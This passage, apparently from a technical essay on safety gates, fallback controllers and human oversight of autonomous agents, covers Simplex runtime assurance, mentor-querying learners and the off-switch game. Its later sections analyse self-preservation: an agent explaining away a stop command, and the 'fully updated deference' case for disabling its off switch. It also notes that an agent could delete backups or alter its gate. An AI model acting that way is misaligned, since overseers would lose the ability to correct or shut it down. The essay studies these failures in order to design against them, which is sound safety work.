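$w_E$ is the agent's initial probability for a model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until the event happens, no evidence can favor the truth over this model. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent therefore keeps considering the model, and the worst case of causing the event is zero reward. The agent then prefers any option with a better worst case, or asks for help, even if nobody has told it which events are bad or described them.

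The drawback is that it treats good events the same way. The mentor has to go first whenever something is new, whether that is driving into a canal or using a new bridge. The required pessimism can also be extreme. If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. At that level, nearly every action is likely to be disastrous under some model the agent considers, so the agent may keep asking for help for a very long time, and the proof gives no limit on how long.

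The agent can learn to do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that an agent will come close to its mentor's performance.

### Is there a usable measure of similarity?

The distance check requires a measure of how far the present situation is from past ones, and that distance must reflect danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres normally mean about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a suitable measure would have to place them far apart. The algorithm can work without the value of $L$ or the details of how the measure is computed, but it does need correct distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector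 of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

An agent that used distances between camera images to decide when to ask for help would fail to ask about thin ice that looks like damp pavement, and would ask needlessly about pavement painted blue. For a software agent, the instructions "delete the test records" and "delete the customer records" differ by one word but can have very different consequences.

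Adding more measurements, such as wheel grip and temperature, makes the robot less likely to miss a danger but gives it more combinations to ask about. The 2025 paper guarantees an upper limit on the share of steps at which the robot asks for help. This limit falls in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of measurements. Ignoring constants, the limit after a million steps is 3% for one measurement, 53% for ten and 93% for a hundred. With ten, halving the limit takes about four million times as many steps. A robot whose measurements vary together might ask much less. Plaut and colleagues also suggest starting with a set of recorded examples, but they do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

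The size of $L$ also matters. On a canal towpath, five centimetres can separate a safe route from the water. The formula still holds if $L$ is large enough, but when $L$ is 50, the total extra risk of $0.01L$ is 0.5, which is too high to be reassuring.

### Is the mentor safe and quick enough?

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. If she has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, an agent with no regret has about the same chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent when no mentor is nearly safe.

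The theorems also assume that the mentor chooses the action herself. They don't cover the many real systems that instead show a person the agent's plan and ask her to approve it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a disastrous sequence of actions, even one too complicated for her to stumble into on her own. For example, an engineer may approve a harmful patch that she would never write herself.

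In Plaut and colleagues' models, the mentor's choice must depend only on what the agent can observe. An operator who avoids a street because she knows that a school is about to close for the day will seem inconsistent to a robot that doesn't know the timetable. So will two operators with different habits who take turns. (Tired or careless operators raise further problems.)

Speed may be the hardest requirement. Thirty robots that each finish a stretch every twenty seconds cover 90 stretches a minute. If they ask for help on 10% of them, the operator gets nine questions a minute. That leaves her less than seven seconds for each, and she may need longer.

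### Is the truth among the candidates?

Every proof here assumes that the agent's list of possibilities contains the right one, be it the mentor's policy, the rule behind the bar fights or the true world-model. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by including every model that a computer could run, but then no computer could do the agent's calculations. A practical version has to use a shorter list. A large neural network could represent almost any mentor, but its VC dimension would usually be so high that the guarantee would be of little use.

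If the list is wrong, the damage depends on the method. Suppose the bar has two instigators. The KWIK learner asks only when its remaining pairs disagree, so once they all agree on a wrong prediction for a guest list, it never asks about that guest list and the error goes uncorrected. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm asks some questions at random, so it would keep receiving answers that contradict its candidates. The designer should track how often these contradictions occur. If the robot's candidates depend only on slope but the mentor also considers whether the ground is wet, the rate of disagreement will level off instead of falling towards zero. At a steady 5%, a million steps contain 50,000 mistakes instead of about 100. The distance check still limits each mistake to $0.0001L$ if it accounts for wetness, but the limit on the total rises from $0.01L$ to $5L$.

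In these models, asking is also safe by assumption, because the environment doesn't change until the mentor answers. A real robot that first notices the ice halfway down a slope may slide into the road before the operator answers. To benefit at all from the guarantee, the robot would have to check for unfamiliar ground while it can still stop. Where it can't stop, it needs something else that can take over at once.

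## Choosing what takes over: a backup controller or a person

When a gate takes control from a subsystem, something else has to take over. The delivery robot's fallbacks so far are stopping at the kerb and calling the operator, and both may fail when the robot is halfway down an icy slope. A designer therefore needs to know in which situations a fallback can still prevent harm, and the gate has to act while the robot is still in one of them.

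### Guarding a complex program with a simple one

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is slow, but engineers have proved that it always sorts correctly. The other is fast but too complex to verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any, and then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

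A steering command is harder to check, because the gate often can't determine whether it is right. But the gate can check whether the backup could still recover if the robot carried out the command. It rejects the command if the backup might not be able to recover, and otherwise gives the complex controller what Sha calls the "benefit of doubt". This design is the *Simplex architecture*. Crenshaw (2008) describes the version in Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, as a way to combine two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

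Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one that uses control laws from the older 747. The main controller should keep the plane within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

### Can the backup still stop the car?

Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller brakes in a straight line, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second, after a delay of half a second. With speed $v$, delay $t$ and braking $a$, the car needs a stopping distance of

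$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{400}{2 \times 5} = 50 \text{ metres}$$

Control must therefore pass to the backup at least 50 metres before the obstacle. The network's confidence has no effect on this. At 45 metres it is too late to switch, even if the network was 99.9% confident at every earlier point. At 200 metres, the gate lets the network drive even if its confidence is 10%, because the backup could still stop the car. (Confidence can still help the gate choose between two controllers while both are within the safe region.)

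The gate also has to allow for what the network might do before the next check. If checks are a tenth of a second apart and the car can accelerate by 3 metres per second every second, it could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second in that time. It would then need another 51.4 metres to stop, so the gate has to switch at about 53.4 metres.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues call this family of methods *runtime assurance* in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). They distinguish states that break no safety rule from states that are safe. A car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A state is safe only if some controller can keep the car from breaking the rule from then on, so the size of the safe region depends on the backup controller.

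A designer can work out that region beforehand, as in the braking formula, or have the gate simulate the backup from the current state and check that it reaches a known safe condition. This can be standing still for a car, while a plane, which can't stop in the air, may need a circle it can fly repeatedly. Regions calculated in advance are often much smaller than they need to be, and long simulations become less accurate as errors build up.

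### Learned controllers and learned backups

Because this check doesn't depend on how the main controller works, a designer can replace or retrain that controller without verifying the gate again. The original design still required a verified backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement by checking the backup's behaviour while the system runs. One way is to keep a complete escape plan in reserve. The gate accepts a new command only if the backup supplies a plan that is safe to carry out after it, and otherwise carries out the last plan that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

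A weak backup makes the gate intervene too often. If the car's backup could brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance would be 90 metres, and the gate would take control from the network much earlier. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem in mobile robots by using several backup controllers and safe regions that depend on the context. Their system remained safe when they introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitating demonstrations.

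Some designs use confidence to move control gradually towards the backup. In *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (2022), Li, Yang and colleagues reduce the weight on a learned controller as needed until a stabilising one has enough influence. They prove that this works under certain assumptions, but also that simply averaging two controllers can make a system unstable even when each keeps it stable alone.

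For example, suppose a robot has two errors, $x$ and $y$. Under the first controller, the next $x$ is $4y$ and the next $y$ is zero. Under the second, the next $x$ is zero and the next $y$ is $4x$. Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. Under their average, the next $x$ is $2y$ and the next $y$ is $2x$, so errors of 1 and 1 become 2 and 2, then 4 and 4, and keep doubling.

### An automatic rescue

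Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in May 2016. The plane dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the plane less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

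The system's requirements rank preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. It must not intervene during landing or refuelling, or when a component it relies on has failed. To decide how long it could wait, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they set the limit at 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to pull up. An intervention within that limit does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

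One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary intervention would probably make pilots turn the system off. A cautious gate can therefore reduce safety if users can disable it. Yet being able to turn the system off also helped pilots trust it.

The gate also needs a rule for when to hand control back. If it hands control back as soon as the car re-enters the safe region, the network may repeatedly speed up and trigger the brakes. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the plane is clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a person to investigate or restart them.

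### What the guarantee needs

The braking calculation relies on a model of how the car moves. On ice, where the car might slow by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 110 metres to stop. A gate that uses the 50-metre figure would switch too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second. Assuming the worst plausible grip avoids this but makes the car drive slowly everywhere. Damage can also change how a vehicle moves, so Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) add a monitor for this uncertainty and a backup that can tolerate some physical failures.

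The designer must also define what is unsafe. A rule against hitting obstacles won't stop the robot from delivering to the wrong door. But this gate's assumptions are explicit enough for engineers to test, unlike those of a confidence gate.

These requirements are much harder to meet for the agent that fixes bugs in a company's software. No equation predicts everything a command will do across the company's systems, and nobody can list every harmful result. Stopping isn't always safe either, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

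A similar check still works for parts of the problem. Suppose the company copies its database every hour and regularly tests that it can restore the copies. The gate can then let the agent edit records freely, because undoing its edits loses at most an hour's work. But restoring a copy can't retrieve customer data that the agent has emailed to a stranger, so the gate should block such emails or refer them to a person.

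The agent must also be unable to alter the copies or the gate. Sha requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one. A car's neural network normally can't rewrite the brake controller, but a software agent with administrator rights may be able to delete the backup.

### The off-switch game

Where no backup controller can judge an action, a designer can ask a person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when an agent has a reason to let her decide. Their agent tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure what she wants. It has three options:

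- It can act without giving her a chance to stop it.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If she always knows what is good for her, she would allow the good action and block the bad one, so asking her is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The 0.8 is the agent's confidence that she would want the result. This confidence can be low even if the agent is sure it can carry out the action.

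Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking such a person is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This is an instance of the value of information, because the agent learns from her decision whether the action is good.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

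$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.2 \times 20 \times e = 8 - 12e$$

Acting at once is better if $e$ exceeds 1/3. More generally, if the agent has confidence $p$ that the action is good, and the gain and loss are $B$ and $L$, asking is better than acting when

$$e < \frac{(1-p)L}{pB + (1-p)L}$$

| Confidence | Value of acting | Value of asking a flawless person | Error rate below which asking is better |
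| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4.00 | 8.00 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.50 | 9.50 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.70 | 9.90 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

The agent becomes less likely to defer as its confidence rises, whether or not that confidence is justified. When it is badly overconfident, it is therefore least likely to ask just when it most needs to. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in an action that has an 80% chance of being right, and the person errs 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and asking 8.9, so it acts, but acting is actually worth 4 and asking 6.8.

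People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by having the person allow an action worth $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. If $\beta$ is 10, a good action is worth 10, and a bad one is worth −20, the person allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. When the agent is 80% confident that its action is good, asking is worth about 5.4 and acting is worth 4, so it asks. At 99% confidence, asking is worth about 7.2 and acting is worth 9.7, so it acts.

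If the agent's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of asking over the agent's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

$\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows the action, and $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. $P(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because her decisions depend on how good the action is, and it shrinks to zero as the agent's uncertainty disappears. The second term is what the agent would lose if her decisions were random.

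An agent shouldn't always defer to a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Making the agent as uncertain as possible isn't a solution either, because it would make the agent less useful. In their simulations, the agent was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

Researchers still disagree about how to model a mistaken person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem as a game in which the robot doesn't know how much the action is worth. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that an earlier analysis of this kind treats an irrational person as someone who always picks the worse option.

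### When the agent explains the stop command away

In the basic game, an agent that asks must accept the answer. A more capable agent might be able to ignore it. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that an action is good and thinks the person decides wrongly 5% of the time. She presses stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is bad rises to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 16\%$$

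The agent still expects continuing to be worth 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 20, or about 5.2, so it has a reason to treat the command as a mistake. If it had started out 80% confident that the action was good, the command would have raised the probability that the action was bad to 83%, and the agent would have stopped. Starting from 99%, it would stop only if a second person, who errs independently, also told it to.

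If an agent's model rules out the real reason people object, no number of objections will change the agent's conclusion. Suppose a delivery robot's model of what customers care about includes speed and damage but not privacy. A customer presses stop because the robot is filming through her window. The robot finds nothing wrong with its speed or the parcel, so it concludes that she pressed the button by accident.

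Research on the game's assumptions has found problems of this kind. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot that infers what a fallible person wants can serve her better than one that follows every order literally. But they found that this can go wrong if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Carey constructed cases in which programming errors in the agent's possible goals removed its reason to obey a shutdown command. He argued that obedience should depend on something smaller and easier to verify than the agent's whole model of human preferences. The Simplex architecture relies on a small verified part for the same reason.

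### Fully updated deference

Suppose the agent's model of human preferences is sound. It may still have a reason to avoid the off switch, because it can learn what the person wants in other ways. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as a reply by MIRI, the organisation of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, to the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, whose members include Hadfield-Menell. The argument goes as follows:

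1. An uncertain agent defers because the person knows something about its goal that the agent doesn't.
2. The agent can learn the same thing by observing her.
3. Once it has learned all it can, her decisions no longer add anything, so it has no reason to defer.
4. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from learning and then acting.

In the example with 80% confidence, suppose the agent can disable the switch and find out for certain whether the action is good, but loses 0.5 in value by doing so. This option is worth 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, while asking a person who errs 10% of the time is worth only 6.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that, in their game, the agent can learn about the objective only from the person's decision.

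A defender of their approach can reply that an agent that has learned what the person wants will make better decisions than she does, so nothing is lost. The disagreement is about whether the agent would be right once it became certain. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that is unsure only about people's favourite colour and plans to cover the universe in paperclips of that colour. Observing people will teach it the colour but never make it doubt the paperclips. Once it knows the colour, it would have no reason to let people switch it off, even though they would need to.

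Giving the agent doubts that it can never resolve doesn't help. If nothing a person does is evidence of what she wants, then pressing the off switch isn't evidence either, and if pressing the switch is evidence, her other behaviour probably is too. Russell's approach would therefore work best if the agent's list of possible goals included the right one, but people would then have much less need for the off switch.

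### How often agents like this one are wrong

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. In a proposal called *corrigibility as outside view*, before the agent overrides a person, it estimates how often agents that reason as it does are right when they are this confident. It could do so by simulating itself with many different people whose preferences the simulation specifies, then checking how often it was right when it concluded that it should disable its off switch.

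Suppose the agent is 99% confident that an action is good, but it was right in only 120 of 200 simulated cases (60%) where it was equally confident and wanted to override the person. If it uses 60% instead of 99%, acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2. Asking someone who errs 10% of the time is worth 5.4 − 0.8 = 4.6, so the agent asks. The pilot who may be short of oxygen adjusts her confidence in the same way.

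This can keep the agent deferring after it has gathered all the evidence, because it still doubts its reasoning about that evidence. But if the agent invents the simulated people from its own model, they will share the model's gaps. The robot that doesn't know about privacy would simulate customers who don't care about privacy, and would find that it was nearly always right. The agent also has to decide which cases count as similar.

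Real cases would be better evidence. A company can log each time the agent would have overruled someone, without letting it do so, and have independent reviewers judge who was right. The gate can then use that record even if the agent's own assessment conflicts with it. Reviewers can miss the same things the agent misses, though, and the most serious disagreements may be too rare for a useful record.

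A good record would also lead such an agent to overrule people more often. This is intended, but some designers want an off switch that works however good the agent's record is. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference and keeping the switch available as separate goals from task reward, weighted so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if the task can earn at most 10 points and disobeying a stop command loses 11, no level of confidence makes disobeying worthwhile. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a way to modify nearly any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts changes, without a loss of performance.

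Such methods need a precise definition of what the agent must do for the person. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define *shutdown instructability* and show that it implies proper shutdown behaviour, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harm to the user. A formal goal protects people only if the agent actually has that goal, so it is still worth keeping the switch physically out of the agent's reach.

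### Giving the person time to take over

Even if an agent never resists the switch, someone has to press it in time. The F-16 pilot was unconscious, and his instructor could only shout. A conscious person may also need several seconds to understand what is happening. If she needs eight, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 160 metres before she acts. If she then brakes with the same delay and force as the backup, the gate must alert her at least 210 metres before the obstacle.

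Rushing her makes her decisions worse. In the off-switch example, suppose she errs 40% of the time if she has five seconds to decide and 10% if she has a minute. The rushed decision is worth 8 − 4.8 = 3.2 on average, less than the 4 the agent would get by acting alone. A decision made in a minute is worth 6.8, or 5.8 if the delay loses 1. If the gate hands her the decision too late, the result can therefore be worse than if the agent had acted alone.

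A backup controller can give the operator that minute. The delivery robot can stop within about a metre on dry pavement and then send her its question. She should see what the robot was trying to do, why it stopped, what it could do next and how long it can safely wait. If she doesn't answer, the robot stays where it is.

The gate should also leave a person only decisions she can make. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) does this for a robot arm that a person steers remotely. For each object she might want, a separate controller suggests a direction. If the suggestions roughly agree, or one clearly dominates, the robot takes more control. If they point in different directions, such as left and right around an obstacle, it gives her more control. She only needs to know where she wants the arm to go, not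 how to move its joints. The tests used simulated users, so they don't show how quickly real people would notice that a decision was theirs.

In some studies, some users preferred to keep control even though the task took longer. When a robot confidently helps with the wrong goal, people can end up working against it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a single faulty sensor could trigger an automatic system called MCAS, which could repeatedly push the nose down against the pilots' commands. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A fallback that can override people therefore needs its own checks and a quick way for them to switch it off.

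On an icy slope, the gate has to decide before the robot starts down. If ice reduces the coefficient of friction to 0.1, brakes alone can't stop a robot on any slope steeper than about 5.7 degrees. The robot can brake briefly at the top to measure the grip, but the ice further down may be slipperier. If the measurement leaves any doubt, the robot should stay at the top and ask the operator for another route.
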